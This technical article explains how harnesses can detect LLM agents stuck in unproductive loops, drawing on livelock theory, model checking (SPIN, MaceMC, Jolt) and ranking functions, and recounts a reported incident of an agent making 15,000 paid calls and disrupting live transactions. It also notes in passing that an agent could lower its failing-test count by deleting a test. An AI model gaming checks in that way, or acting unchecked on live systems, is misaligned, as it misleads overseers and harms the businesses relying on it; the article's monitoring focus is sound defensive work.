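# Detecting unproductive repetition in language model agents when no two actions are identical

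## How agents repeat themselves, and why checks for identical actions miss it

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops or something stops it. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, runs the actions, keeps the history and enforces limits on time and money. To act, the model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments, such as `run_command` with the argument `ls`, a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the call and returns an observation, which is whatever came back from the environment, such as a list of files, a web page or an error message. It then adds the call and the observation to the history and passes the history to the model for the next choice. The full record of one run, including the model's reasoning,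 tool calls and observations, is called the trajectory.

Companies increasingly leave such agents to work alone. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes a move within about a year from assistants that retrieve knowledge for people to systems that call other software and adjust production settings themselves. With nobody watching each step, a run can go wrong in an undramatic way. The agent keeps making the same kind of attempt, each attempt fails or achieves nothing, and the run goes on until the money, the time or someone's patience runs out. The term for this here is unproductive cycling. (Computer scientists have long had a related word, livelock, for a program that keeps acting but never does the useful thing it should.)

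An agent stuck in a loop rarely repeats itself word for word. Most models choose each word with some randomness, so the same intention can produce different text. Seeing the last failure in the history also tends to make the model change something, and the easiest changes are small ones, such as a search phrase, a command option or a line of code. In very long runs, the harness may shorten the history to fit the model's context window. The model then no longer sees earlier failures, and the agent may retry an idea in new words.

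### How an exact-match check works

The simplest defence is to check for identical actions. Before running a tool call, the harness writes it in a fixed form, such as the tool's name followed by the arguments in alphabetical order. It then computes a hash of that text, a short string that is the same for identical texts and, for practical purposes, different if even one character changes. It compares this hash with those of the last ten or twenty calls. If enough match, it blocks the call, warns the model or ends the run.

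CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026), a guide for developers, includes a check that blocks a call when the same tool and arguments recur within a window of recent calls. The check takes almost no computation, needs no second model, and raises alarms that are easy to audit by comparing the matching calls. But the guide warns that a duplicate detector "will not stop ten different searches", so it adds cruder limits on the number of calls to each tool, the time and steps of the whole run, and spending at the cloud provider.

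Canonicalisation extends the check by rewriting actions into a standard form before comparing them. A mild version puts the arguments in a fixed order. A more aggressive one removes extra spaces, writes file paths in full and drops flags, the options that a user adds to a command. Each such step catches more repeats but risks merging actions that differ. For example, in the version-control program Git, `git push` publishes a programmer's changes, while `git push --dry-run` only shows what would happen, but a check that drops flags would treat them as the same action.

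### Two traces

Two invented traces illustrate the difficulty. In both, an agent edits `parse_date`, a Python function that turns text into dates, four times. After each edit, it runs the tests with `pytest`, a common Python testing program. It varies the flags from round to round, but they don't affect which tests pass.

| Round | Test command (both traces) | Edit in trace A | Result in trace A | Edit in trace B | Result in trace B |
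|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | Swaps day and month in the format string | 1 failed, 0.41 s | Accepts the day before the month | 5 failed |
| 2 | `pytest --cache-clear tests/test_dates.py` | Replaces the format string with a text pattern | 1 failed, 0.38 s | Accepts two-digit years | 3 failed |
| 3 | `pytest --color=no tests/test_dates.py` | Adds a "day first" option, on by default | 1 failed, 0.44 s | Accepts the names of months | 1 failed |
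| 4 | `pytest --maxfail=9 tests/test_dates.py` | Splits the text at the slashes and builds the date by hand | 1 failed, 0.40 s | Removes stray spaces | 0 failed |

In trace A, the same assertion (a line in a test that states what the result should be) fails every time. The function should read "03/04/2026" as 3 April, but it returns 4 March. All four edits are reasonable, but the tests load an older copy of the code from another folder, where the agent never looks, so no change to the file it is editing can affect the outcome. Only the reported running time changes between runs. In trace B, the tests load the right file, and the number of failures falls from 5 to 3 to 1 to 0.

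An exact-match check flags neither trace, because the eight tool calls in each (four edits and four test runs) all have different texts and therefore different hashes. This is correct for trace B but misses the repetition in trace A. Extending the check to the observations would not fix the miss, because the times in them (0.41, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.40 seconds) make those four texts different too.

The four edits in trace A are near-duplicates. Their text differs, but each tries to make the function read the day first. The obvious remedy is to check for similar actions instead of identical ones. A crude measure of similarity divides the number of words two commands share by the number of distinct words across both. The plain test command and any of the longer ones share two words out of three, which gives 0.67. Any two of the longer ones share two out of four, which gives 0.5. If the check counts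 scores of 0.5 or higher as alike, all six pairs of test commands in trace A are alike, and the check raises an alarm.

The check also goes off in trace B. The test commands are the same in both traces, so their scores are the same, and no threshold can separate the two runs. Embedding similarity, which uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers and then compares the lists, has the same problem because it gives a pair of texts the same score whichever trace they come from. The edits differ slightly more, since those in trace A all target the order of day and month, while those in trace B each deal with a different format. A fine enough comparison might detect that difference, but it isn't why the agent in trace A is stuck. If that agent had tried four unrelated repairs, the tests would still have loaded the old file and failed in the same way.

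Two standard measures of these errors are precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that raise an alarm. On this pair of traces, where only A should raise an alarm, the exact-match check has a recall of zero, while the crude similarity check has a recall of one and a precision of one half.

### Alike actions, alike results, and a nearer goal

The comparison combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the actions are alike, which a harness can check from the tool calls alone. The second is whether the results are alike. Checking this requires the observations and a rule about which details to ignore, such as running times, timestamps or the names of temporary files. Such a rule is an abstraction, meaning that it treats different texts as the same by leaving out part of their content. The third is whether the goal is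 any closer. This depends on what the goal is, and checking it requires a progress signal, which is a quantity that tracks the goal during the run. The count of failing tests serves well in trace B, but a request for a good summary of a market has no such count.

The answers can combine in almost any way:

| Case | Actions alike? | Results alike? | Goal closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | Yes, nearly | Yes, apart from the running time | No |
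| Trace B | Yes, nearly | No, the failures fall | Yes |
| Asking whether a slow job has finished | Yes, exactly | Yes, until the last time | Yes, if the job is running properly |
| Fetching a long list page by page | Yes, nearly | No, new records each time | Yes |
| Ten different searches that turn up nothing useful | No, or only loosely | No | No |

The last row shows that results can change without the agent making progress. Ten searches can return ten sets of pages that the agent has never seen, none of which bears on its question. Comparing results would miss these searches, although it would have flagged trace A, once the check ignored the running time, and would not have flagged trace B.

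### Why sound work repeats itself

The middle rows show productive repetition, in which an agent repeats a kind of action and each round brings the goal closer. A detector that treats all repetition as a fault will interrupt much of this work, because many computer tasks require repetition.

Polling is the clearest example of an exact-match check failing in the opposite direction, by flagging an agent that is working correctly. Suppose an agent starts a build, the process that turns source code into a finished program, and the build takes twenty minutes. If the agent checks every thirty seconds whether the build has finished, it makes forty identical calls and gets the same answer, "running", to all but the last. General limits can also stop the agent too early. The sample code from CodeReport Global sets a default limit of 120 seconds and 40 steps, and the time limit would end this run after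 about four calls. A developer can exempt polling from the check, but a build that has hung may also return "running" indefinitely, so its transcript can be identical to that of a healthy build until the healthy one finishes.

Paging produces near-duplicate actions. Many services return long lists in pages, so an agent that needs 3,000 records at 100 per page sends thirty requests that differ only in one number. A similarity check would count these as thirty copies of one action. The useful evidence is the new records in each observation and the service's indication of how many pages remain.

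Rounds of testing and fixing, as in trace B, are the hardest to exempt because they look so much like the failure the detector is meant to find. They also show that the exact-match check can be wrong in both directions on the same kind of work. If the agent in trace B had used the plain command every time, its four test runs would have been identical, and a check that blocks the third identical call in a window would have stopped the third run. At that point the latest count was three failures, and the agent had already made the edit that would reduce it to one. The same check would have missed the agent in trace A, because that agent keeps changing its flags.

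### What an unchecked run can cost

In a 2026 case with no attacker involved, an agent ran up a bill of about $50,000 by repeatedly trying to correct one record. A financial-services company had set the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct access to read and change the internal billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, an entry that should have meant "no data", and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services in under an hour and disrupting live business transactions. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Mandiant's report of the incident for Help Net Security, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it from that report and its coverage.

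Those figures work out to more than four calls a second at a little over three dollars each, but they don't establish that the calls were identical. Churchill gives the trigger, the number of calls and the cost, but not the arguments of any call. To "brute-force a correction" ordinarily means to try many candidates in turn, which would suggest near-duplicates, but it could also mean sending one failing request thousands of times. The simplest check, which looks for identical calls within a window of ten, would have caught identical requests within seconds, at a cost of about $30, but it would have missed all 15,000 calls if each carried a slightly different value.

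Churchill, whose company runs its own agents unattended for days at a time, argues for a hard ceiling on spending and call rate, which works in either case. The harness checks the ceiling before each paid action, and if the run reaches it, the harness halts the run and alerts a person. A dashboard or billing alert comes too late for a run that spends its money within the hour. In Churchill's example, the ceiling stops the agent at call two hundred. At the incident's average rate, the agent would have reached that call after 48 seconds and spent about $670. Churchill would also limit the agent to proposing ledger corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply. This would have kept the loop away from live transactions, though it would not have ended it.

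Such ceilings seem well justified wherever an agent can spend money. They limit the damage without requiring a judgment about whether the agent is making progress, but this also means they can stop useful work. A ledger with 15,000 genuine anomalies might need 15,000 calls, and a ceiling low enough to contain a runaway agent would also cut the legitimate job short. Counting the anomalies still open would distinguish the two runs, which counting calls cannot do.

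Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it cannot resolve. The qualification "cannot resolve" matters because a rule to stop at the first error would end trace B after one round, with five tests failing and three edits still needed for a fix. But the harness must then determine, after a failed attempt, whether another one is worth making.

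## Livelock in concurrent programs: repeated states and proofs of progress

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before language models, in programs made of several processes that run at once. Each process may follow its instructions correctly while the program as a whole makes no progress. The order in which the processes take turns also varies between runs, and there are far too many possible orders to test them all. Researchers therefore developed ways to state precisely that a program must eventually do its work, and to find the runs in which it never does.

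### Two processes that keep giving way

Suppose that two processes, P and Q, each need two locks, A and B, before they can do some work. A lock is a marker that only one process can hold at a time, and it protects something shared, such as a file. P takes A first, and Q takes B first. If a process then finds the other lock busy, it releases the one it holds and starts again. Programmers add this rule to avoid deadlock, in which each process would hold one lock and wait forever for the other. But if P and Q take strict turns, this can happen:

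| Step | Action | Locks held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P takes A | P has A |
| 2 | Q takes B | P has A, Q has B |
| 3 | P finds B busy | P has A, Q has B |
| 4 | Q finds A busy | P has A, Q has B |
| 5 | P releases A | Q has B |
| 6 | Q releases B | None |

After step 6, both processes are back where they began, and the same six steps can follow. This is livelock, in which the processes keep running but neither ever does its work. If P had taken two turns in a row at the start, it would have got both locks and finished, avoiding the livelock.

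A similar contest can occur in FireWire, a standard for connecting computers and multimedia devices. The devices elect a leader whenever the set of connected devices changes, and two can end up competing for the role. Each then chooses a short or a long wait. One becomes the leader if the waits differ; otherwise they compete again, and the rules don't limit how often this can happen.

### Safety and liveness

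*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the requirements on such programs into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that P and Q never hold the same lock at once. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that a process that wants both locks eventually gets them. The six-step loop satisfies this safety property but violates this liveness property.

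Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of acceptable executions.

- A set S is a safety property if every execution outside S has a finite opening part that no continuation can bring back into S.
- A set L is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence of states α, there is an infinite sequence β such that α followed by β belongs to L.

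Under their definition of liveness, "no partial execution is irremediable". They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the instruction "make the date tests pass without touching any other function" has a safety part (not touching other functions) and a liveness part (eventually making the tests pass). The harness can detect a forbidden edit as soon as the agent makes it, but however long the tests have been failing, they could still pass later.

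No log of a run, however long, can refute a pure liveness property, because a log is a finite sequence α and, by definition, some continuation β makes it acceptable. In the lock contest, P may still take two turns in a row after a thousand rounds. After four failed edits in trace A, or even four hundred, the agent may still open the other folder and find the old copy of the code.

A monitor that has to raise an alarm at some point must therefore check something stronger. It can set a deadline, such as "the tests pass within 40 steps", which is violated if 40 steps go by without a pass. The ceilings on spending and call rate that Churchill recommends work the same way. The monitor can instead require a measure to keep falling, such as "every test run has fewer failures than the one before", which is violated the first time the number of failures doesn't fall. Both requirements are safety properties.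 Like the ceilings, requiring a measure to keep falling can make the monitor flag an agent that would have succeeded, for instance one that had to break something briefly in order to repair it.

### Searching for loops without progress

A model checker explores every state that a model of the program can reach, while a log covers only one run. A state includes the values of all variables and the position of each process in its code. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) describes one of the best-known tools of this kind. SPIN's modelling language permits only a finite number of states.

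That restriction lets the tool search for endless runs by looking for a loop that the program can reach. In the lock example, each process is always in one of four positions: at the start, holding one lock, holding one lock after finding the other busy, or working with both. This gives 16 combinations. While one process has both locks, the other can only be at the start, which rules out five combinations and leaves 11. A run of 11 steps passes through 12 states, so it must visit at least one state twice. Similarly, an endless run of any finite system must return to an earlier state, and the steps between the two visits can then repeat forever.

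Many loops are harmless, since a web server that answers requests all day also returns to the same states. The user of SPIN therefore marks the states that count as progress. *Correctness Requirements*, a textbook chapter on the tool's modelling language, suggests states in which a process increases a sequence number or delivers data to a receiver. A loop that contains no marked state is a non-progress cycle. If the user marks the position in which a process holds both locks, the six-step loop is such a cycle, and the tool reports it. (The chapter keeps the word "livelock" for a different fault, an endless loop through states that the user has marked as ones that must not recur forever.)

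SPIN finds loops with a nested depth-first search. The first search follows each path as deep as it goes and notes the suspicious states it reaches. A second search then checks whether each of these states has a path back to itself. For non-progress cycles, that path must consist of unmarked states. If SPIN finds such a path, it joins the two paths and prints them as a complete example of the fault. According to Holzmann, checking a simple liveness property this way takes about twice as long as checking a safety property and needs hardly any more memory.

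However, the result depends on which states are marked as progress. According to Spin's manual page *progress*, users sometimes label the loss of a message as progress so that the tool ignores endless runs in which the network keeps losing messages. That is reasonable if nobody expects the program to work on such a network. A similar choice in an agent's monitor could be a serious mistake. If the monitor counted every newly seen web page as progress, an agent could make ten thousand useless searches without ever completing a non-progress cycle.

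### Fairness assumptions

A model checker would also find a shorter loop in the lock example. While P holds A, Q repeatedly takes B, finds A busy and releases B, and P never gets a turn. This loop is weak evidence of a flaw in the program, because an ordinary operating system eventually gives every process a turn. Lamport observed that executions which always choose the same process are harmless in safety proofs, but that liveness proofs must rule them out. An assumption that rules them out is called a fairness assumption.

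SPIN offers one called weak fairness, under which a process whose next step stays available forever will eventually take it. P can check lock B at any moment, so weak fairness removes the three-step loop. It does not remove the six-step loop, because both processes move in every round. FireWire needs a stronger assumption, that the two competing devices will eventually choose different waits. This would be safe to assume if each device tossed a fair coin, since the chance of ten equal choices in a row would be 1 in 1,024, but it would be false if both followed the same fixed rule, and the loop would then actually occur.

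The belief that an agent will find the right idea if it keeps trying has the same form. It may be true, but nobody has established it for a typical task, and the attempts are not independent. In trace A, each failed edit is added to the history and may make the agent more likely to edit the same file again. Even a true assumption of this kind may be of little use. If the agent had a 1 in 100 chance of checking the other folder in each round, it would need 100 rounds on average to do so.

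### Ranking functions

The usual way to prove that a program reaches its goal is to find a measure of the distance left and show that every step reduces it. Lotan and Shoham (2024), in *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic*, give the standard definition. A ranking function f assigns to each state a value from a set with an order <, and for every step from a state s to a state s′ in which the goal has not yet occurred, f(s′) < f(s). The set must also be well-founded, which means that no sequence of its values can decrease forever. The whole numbers from zero upwards are well-founded, but the positive fractions are not, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... never stops decreasing.

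One number is often not enough, so proofs use pairs or longer lists, ordered lexicographically, like words in a dictionary. The second parts matter only if the first are equal. Lotan and Shoham illustrate this with a binary counter that counts down to zero. With two bits, it starts at 11, which is binary for 3. The left-hand bit has position 0 and the right-hand bit has position 1, where a pointer starts. If the pointer is at a 1, the program changes it to 0 and moves the pointer back to the right-hand end. If the pointer is at a 0, the program changes it to 1 and moves the pointer left, much like borrowing in subtraction by hand.

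| Steps taken | Bits | Pointer | Number shown by the bits | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1 | 3 | (3, 1) |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | (2, 1) |
| 2 | 11 | 0 | 3 | (2, 0) |
| 3 | 01 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 4 | 00 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |

The first part of the rank is the value of the bits when the pointer was last at the right-hand end, and the second is the pointer's position. The rank falls at every step. From (2, 0) to (1, 1), it falls even though the second part rises, because the first part falls and is compared before the second.

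The number shown by the bits goes from 3 to 2 and back to 3 before it reaches zero. A monitor that used this number as its measure, which looks like the natural choice, would report a setback in a program that works correctly. An agent reorganising a file may likewise have more failing tests halfway through than at the start.

The proof depends on the ban on rises. If a program may undo a gain now and then, its count of failing tests could run 5, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on forever. Half of the later steps are improvements, and every count after the first is better than the starting point, but the count never reaches zero. A measure that only tends to improve therefore can't prove that a run will end. Even steady improvement is not enough if the set of values isn't well-founded. For example, a second model that grades drafts of a report could give scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.87, 0.88 and so on,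 with ever smaller gains, without the report reaching the required standard.

Lotan and Shoham give a version of the rule, for use with fairness assumptions, in which the rank must never rise but needs to fall only after a particular event that is certain to keep recurring. For an agent, that event could be a completed round of editing and testing, and the rank could stay the same while the agent reads files between rounds.

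A monitor guarantees much less than a proof. A ranking function covers every step the program could take, while the counts 5, 3, 1 in trace B cover only the steps the agent took, and nothing guaranteed that its fourth edit would help. Researchers have begun to apply ranking arguments to the programs that run agents. A harness can also enforce progress during a run, for example by requiring a new lowest count of failing tests within every three test runs. Starting from five failures, the count can reach a new low at most five times, so the agent either succeeds or triggers an alarm within 15 further test runs. This rule would stop trace A after round 4 and never interrupt trace B. It works only while the set of tests stays fixed, since an agent could also lower the count by deleting a test.

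### Saving a state and watching for its return

Many verification tools can check only safety properties. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) showed how to make such tools find endless runs by adding a small recorder to the model. The recorder may save the current state at any one step, and it keeps that copy for the rest of the run. It also sets a flag when the required event happens. The tool then checks the safety property that the flag is set whenever the current state equals the saved one. It explores every possible choice of which state to save.

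The first example is a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, so it never meets the requirement that it eventually reach −1. If the recorder saves the first 0, the same state returns four steps later with the flag still unset, and the safety check then fails.

The researchers compare this with a plain deadline. The model has five possible states, counting −1, so if five steps pass without the event, some state has repeated and an endless run without the event exists. A long enough deadline is therefore exact in a finite system, but it must always allow for the worst case. In a variant with a counter up to 16 and a shortest loop of two steps, the deadline method needed 17 rounds of search to find the fault, while the saved-state method needed two.

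The method enlarges the search. A model with n reachable states can grow to as many as 2n(n + 1), so the 11 states of the lock example could become 264. The method took up to six times as long as the conventional check to verify a correct model of FireWire's leader election. It adds a further flag for each fairness assumption and counts a loop as a fault only if every assumption has held at least once within the loop.

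A finite system has a ranking function exactly when it has no loops. If the rank falls at every step, no state can repeat, because it would have to rank below itself. Lin and Rümmer (2020), in *Regular Model Checking Revisited*, rely on this for systems in which each starting state can reach only finitely many states. They accept any ranking relation that covers every reachable step, is transitive and never ranks a state below itself.

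### Systems that never return to the same state

The argument fails when a system has infinitely many states, because a run can go on forever without repeating one. *Reducing Liveness to Safety in First-Order Logic* (Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues, 2018) uses the ticket protocol, which manages access to a shared resource like a queue at a bakery. Each thread (a kind of process) takes the next number, waits until a display shows that number, uses the resource and moves the display on by one. If a bug let each new thread go straight to the front, a waiting thread could wait forever while others kept arriving, and the full state would be new every time because the numbers only go up.

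An abstraction that sorts the infinitely many states into finitely many groups brings repeats back, because an endless run must return to some group. But such an abstraction generally creates loops that the real system doesn't have. Padon and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the abstraction separately for each run. If a thread takes ticket 7 while the display shows 5, the abstraction from then on tracks only the threads that have already run and the tickets issued up to that moment. If the protocol is correct, at least one of those threads changes its state by the time each has had another turn, because one of them is next in line. The abstract state therefore doesn't repeat before the waiting thread's ticket comes up.

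If the comparison included every later ticket, no state would repeat and the check would miss the queue-jumping bug. If it included only the fact that one thread is waiting, the state would repeat immediately, even in a correct protocol whose display is moving steadily from 5 to 7.

The method catches every endless run that violates the requirement, as long as the fairness assumptions hold, but it can also flag a correct system as faulty. In a follow-up, *Temporal Prophecy for Proving Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems*, Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues describe this imprecision as inherent in turning liveness into safety for infinite-state systems.

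Ranking functions work even when no state repeats. *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) gives the ticket protocol a rank with four parts. The second is the number of tickets ahead of the waiting thread, which is 2 when it holds ticket 7 and the display shows 5. The third records whether any thread is using the resource. The first and fourth are countdowns to future events, such as the next turn of the thread whose number is on the display. A proof can assume these countdowns because it covers complete infinite runs. A monitor of a live system could read the second and third parts but could not determine the countdowns.

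### Choosing an abstraction for an agent

An agent resembles the ticket protocol more than the two processes with their locks. Its history grows with each step, so its full state never repeats. Shortening the history to fit the context window makes a repeat possible in principle, but not in practice. If the window holds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and each token has 100,000 possible values, there are 10^1,000,000 ways to fill it. Only an abstract state can repeat within a useful time, and the monitor's designer has to decide which details that state omits.

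Traces A and B show what depends on that decision. Suppose a monitor compares one of the following after each test run and raises an alarm if it has seen the same thing before:

| What the monitor compares | Trace A | Trace B | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test report, including the running time | Four different states | Four different states | Neither |
| Text of `parse_date` and the report without the time | Four different states | Four different states | Neither |
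| Which tests fail, and with what message | One state, four times | Four different states | A only |
| Whether all tests pass | "No" four times | "No" three times, then "yes" | Both |

The first two abstractions are too fine. The second removes the running time, but the text of the function still changes in every round without affecting the result. The last is too coarse because it treats five failures and one failure as the same state. The third separates the traces, but only because the messages in these tests contain nothing that varies by accident, such as the current time.

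Even with the right abstraction, a repeated state is weaker evidence of a loop than it is in a model checker. When a full state repeats, everything that could happen the first time can happen again, including the same loop, but an abstract state leaves out details that may have changed what happens next. In trace A, those details include the record of failed edits, which might lead the agent to ask whether the tests are loading the right file. The state under the third abstraction also repeats as early as round 2, when the agent has made only one further attempt. The theory doesn't specify how many repeats to allow, so the limit is a judgment about the agent and the task.

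Coarse abstractions can also cause false alarms on long runs. If the abstract state can take only m values, any run with more than m test rounds must repeat one, however well the work is going. An agent whose failure counts run 5, 3, 4, 2, 3, 1, 0 finishes the job, but a monitor that compares counts would raise an alarm at the second 3. Progress marks, as in SPIN, reduce this problem. If the monitor counts each new lowest failure count as progress and ignores repeats with progress in between, it lets this agent finish, because the count falls to 2 between the two 3s. It also raises no alarm on trace B, even if the only state it compares is whether all tests pass. It still raises one on trace A, where the failure count never falls below its first-round value.

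The method of Padon and colleagues suggests choosing which details to keep by fixing a finite list when the task begins and watching only the items on it. The list could be the tests that fail at the start for a coding agent, or the anomalies open at the start for an agent correcting a ledger. New errors, files and messages would then not make the state look new, just as tickets issued later don't affect the thread holding ticket 7. But this requires a task whose unfinished parts someone can list in advance.

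## Finding livelock in running software: MaceMC, Jolt, Looper and network overload

SPIN checks a hand-written model of a program. The real program may contain mistakes that the model leaves out, and it usually has too many states to explore in full. Other methods work on the running code. They don't explore every state, and most don't provide proof either. A harness watching an agent has much the same limits.

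### Live, transient and dead states

*Life, Death, and the Critical Transition* (Killian, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) describes MaceMC, a model checker that runs the actual code of distributed systems. These are programs that run on several computers, called nodes, and exchange messages. The researchers' own systems included a version of Pastry, which links nodes in a ring. Over three years of use, some nodes occasionally failed to rejoin the ring after a restart, and the researchers could never reproduce the failure to study it.

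To use MaceMC, a programmer writes a test of the whole system's state, such as "following the links from node to node reaches every node". The system may fail this test for a while, for instance when a node has just restarted, but it must always come to pass it again. Each state then belongs to one of three types:

- A live state passes the test.
- A transient state fails the test, but some continuation leads to a live state.
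- A dead state fails the test, and no continuation leads to a live state.

MaceMC searches for runs that enter a dead state. The critical transition is the step that takes the system into its first dead state.

A safety property that forbids the dead states would catch the same faults, but it is hard to write without already knowing the fault. MaceTransport, one of the systems, delivers messages reliably over an unreliable network. Its liveness property requires only that, eventually, no message is still waiting for an acknowledgement. The matching safety property has to list every place where a message or its acknowledgement could legitimately be at any moment. The researchers' attempt gives six alternatives and is left unfinished.

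### How MaceMC finds the critical transition

MaceMC combines all the nodes and a simulated network in one program. At each step, it picks a node and one of the events waiting there, such as an arriving message or an expired timer, and runs the code that handles the event. It also controls every other source of chance, including lost messages, random numbers and the clock. Its choices therefore determine the whole run, so MaceMC can return to any earlier state by restarting and repeating the choices up to that point.

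MaceMC first tries every possible sequence of choices up to a fixed depth. The number of sequences grows exponentially, so this is practical only for about 25 to 30 steps, when most systems are still starting up. Even after 50 steps, only 60% of the sampled MaceTransport runs and none of the Pastry runs had reached a live state, so it is normal for a run to fail the liveness test at the end of this search.

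MaceMC extends each short sequence with a random walk, choosing every further event at random. If the walk reaches a live state, MaceMC drops the run and tries the next sequence. If the walk goes on for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps without reaching one, MaceMC reports a suspected liveness violation. The researchers based this limit on measurements. In the four systems they tested, every sampled run reached a live state within 10,000 steps, so they regarded a run that needed 80,000 as a significant outlier.

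The programmer now has a record of tens of thousands of steps that contains the mistake. To find it, MaceMC goes back to a state in the record and starts up to k new random walks from there. If one of them reaches a live state, the earlier state was not dead. If all of them fail, MaceMC treats the earlier state as dead. Every state after a dead state is also dead, so MaceMC doesn't need to test each step. Suppose the critical transition is step 700 and MaceMC begins at step 50. It doubles the step number until recovery fails, testing steps 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. It then repeatedly halves the gap between 400 and 800, and after nine more tests it has found that the system recovers from step 699 but not from step 700.

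Two parts of this procedure are heuristic. The deadline may be too short for a slow but healthy run, and k failed walks don't prove that a state is dead. If 5% of random walks from a state would recover, the chance that all 20 walks fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 60 walks, it is about 5%. The researchers used values of k between 20 and 60. With k = 20, the reported step was occasionally off by up to two steps, and with k = 60 they saw no such errors.

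Choosing all events with equal probability also produced unrealistic runs, such as one in which the same timer expired seven times in a row. These runs took longer to reach a live state and were harder to understand, so the researchers weighted each type of event roughly by how often it occurs in practice.

### What MaceMC found

Killian and colleagues tested four systems. RandTree arranges nodes in a tree, and Chord, like Pastry, arranges them in a ring.

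| System | Liveness bugs | Safety bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaceTransport | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| RandTree | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Pastry | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Chord | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| All | 31 | 21 | 52 |

The researchers had already debugged three of the four systems by hand, all except the new Chord implementation, and those three still contained 33 bugs. One was the old Pastry fault, in which messages from a node trying to rejoin under its former identifier went to nodes that had not joined the ring themselves. The median search took about five minutes, and finding the critical transition took about nine more.

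One of the MaceTransport bugs is a clear case of livelock. A sender opens a connection with message 2001. A timer expires while that message is still travelling, so the sender opens a second connection with message 6001. Message 6001 arrives first, and the receiver acknowledges it. When 2001 arrives, the receiver wrongly treats the newer connection as out of date, closes it and opens the older one. The acknowledgement of 6001 then reaches the sender, which starts sending data on the connection the receiver has closed. From then on, the sender keeps resending message 6002, and the receiver keeps ignoring it and acknowledging 2001.

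The critical transition is the arrival of that acknowledgement. MaceMC also gives the programmer a successful run that matches the failed one for as long as possible. In the successful run, the sender still had the timer that the acknowledgement removed in the failed one. That timer was set to resend 6001, which could have brought the two sides back into agreement.

The researchers found no false alarms among the violations they identified, although a person had to check each one. The four systems they tested were all by the same group and written in a language designed to make such checks easy. MaceMC also leaves some cases undecided. In its first run of Chord, no walk recovered even from the starting point, so MaceMC couldn't determine whether the system was dead or just slow. The researchers saw that the nodes had finished joining by step 11 and had done only routine maintenance for tens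 of thousands of steps since, and they correctly suspected a bug.

A run can also fail forever without entering a dead state. The researchers give the example of a scheduler that should balance work between two servers but always happens to choose the same one. It could choose the other at any time, so every state is transient and there is no critical transition to find. The lock contest between P and Q is also of this type, since P could still take two turns in a row. Other faults only delay success. Killian, Nagaraj and colleagues point out in *Finding Latent Performance Bugs in Systems Implementations* that recovery mechanisms can make serious errors look like poor performance. A system with such an error would pass a test that only checks whether it eventually recovers.

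### Jolt and loops that repeat a state

When a program stops responding, its user can't tell whether it is still working or stuck in an infinite loop. *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt* (Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues, 2011) presents a tool that compares the program's state at the start of each pass through a loop with its state one pass earlier. If the two states are the same and nothing outside the loop can interfere, every later pass will also be the same. To keep the comparison small, Jolt records only the parts of memory that the pass has written to.

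One of their test cases was a bug in `grep`, a program that searches text. To colour the matches in a line, `grep` looked for the next match and then moved forward by that match's length. But the pattern `[0-9]*` means "any number of digits, including none", so it also matches empty text. An empty match has length zero, so `grep` didn't move forward and found the same match forever.

Even in this loop, the full state changes, because each pass prints colour codes, which may alter counters inside the standard library. Jolt detects the loop only because the researchers specified which side effects of library functions it should ignore. A monitor similarly has to ignore the running time in trace A's test reports.

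Jolt detected seven of eight infinite loops in five programs, each in less than 0.6 seconds. It can also make the program jump out of the loop and continue. In all eight cases, leaving the loop gave more useful output than ending the program, although the researchers had to trigger the jump themselves for the loop that Jolt missed. That loop was in `indent`, which tidies the layout of program code. After reaching the end of certain files, `indent` added an empty character to its output on every pass, so no two states were equal.

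Jolt also misses loops that alternate between two states, because it compares only consecutive passes. It can raise a false alarm when a program has several threads, since one thread may wait for another by repeatedly checking a shared variable. The waiting thread's state is identical on every pass, but the loop ends as soon as the other thread changes the variable. A similar check can raise the same false alarm on an agent that is polling a build.

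### Looper and sets that a program never leaves

A loop that only increments a counter is enough to escape Jolt:

```
n = 1
while n > 0:
    n = n + 1
```

The value of n is 1, then 2, then 3, so no state ever returns. The loop still can't end, because adding one to a positive number always gives another positive number. This argument concerns the set of all positive numbers, which is an example of a recurrent set. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2008), in *Proving non-termination*, introduced a method of searching for endless runs, and later researchers credit them with this idea. A set G of states is recurrent if:

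- the program can reach a state in G, and
- from every state in G, at least one possible step leads to a state in G.

*Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated state as a trivial example of evidence that a program may never end. In the paper's terms, a state that leads back to itself is a recurrent set with one member, and the six-step loop in the lock contest is one with six members.

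The set G is closed if every possible step from a state in G leads to a state in G, so a program that enters it can never leave. MaceMC's dead states form a closed set, but the six states of the lock contest don't, because P and Q can still leave the loop. The counter loop has only one possible step from each state, so the two conditions are the same for that loop.

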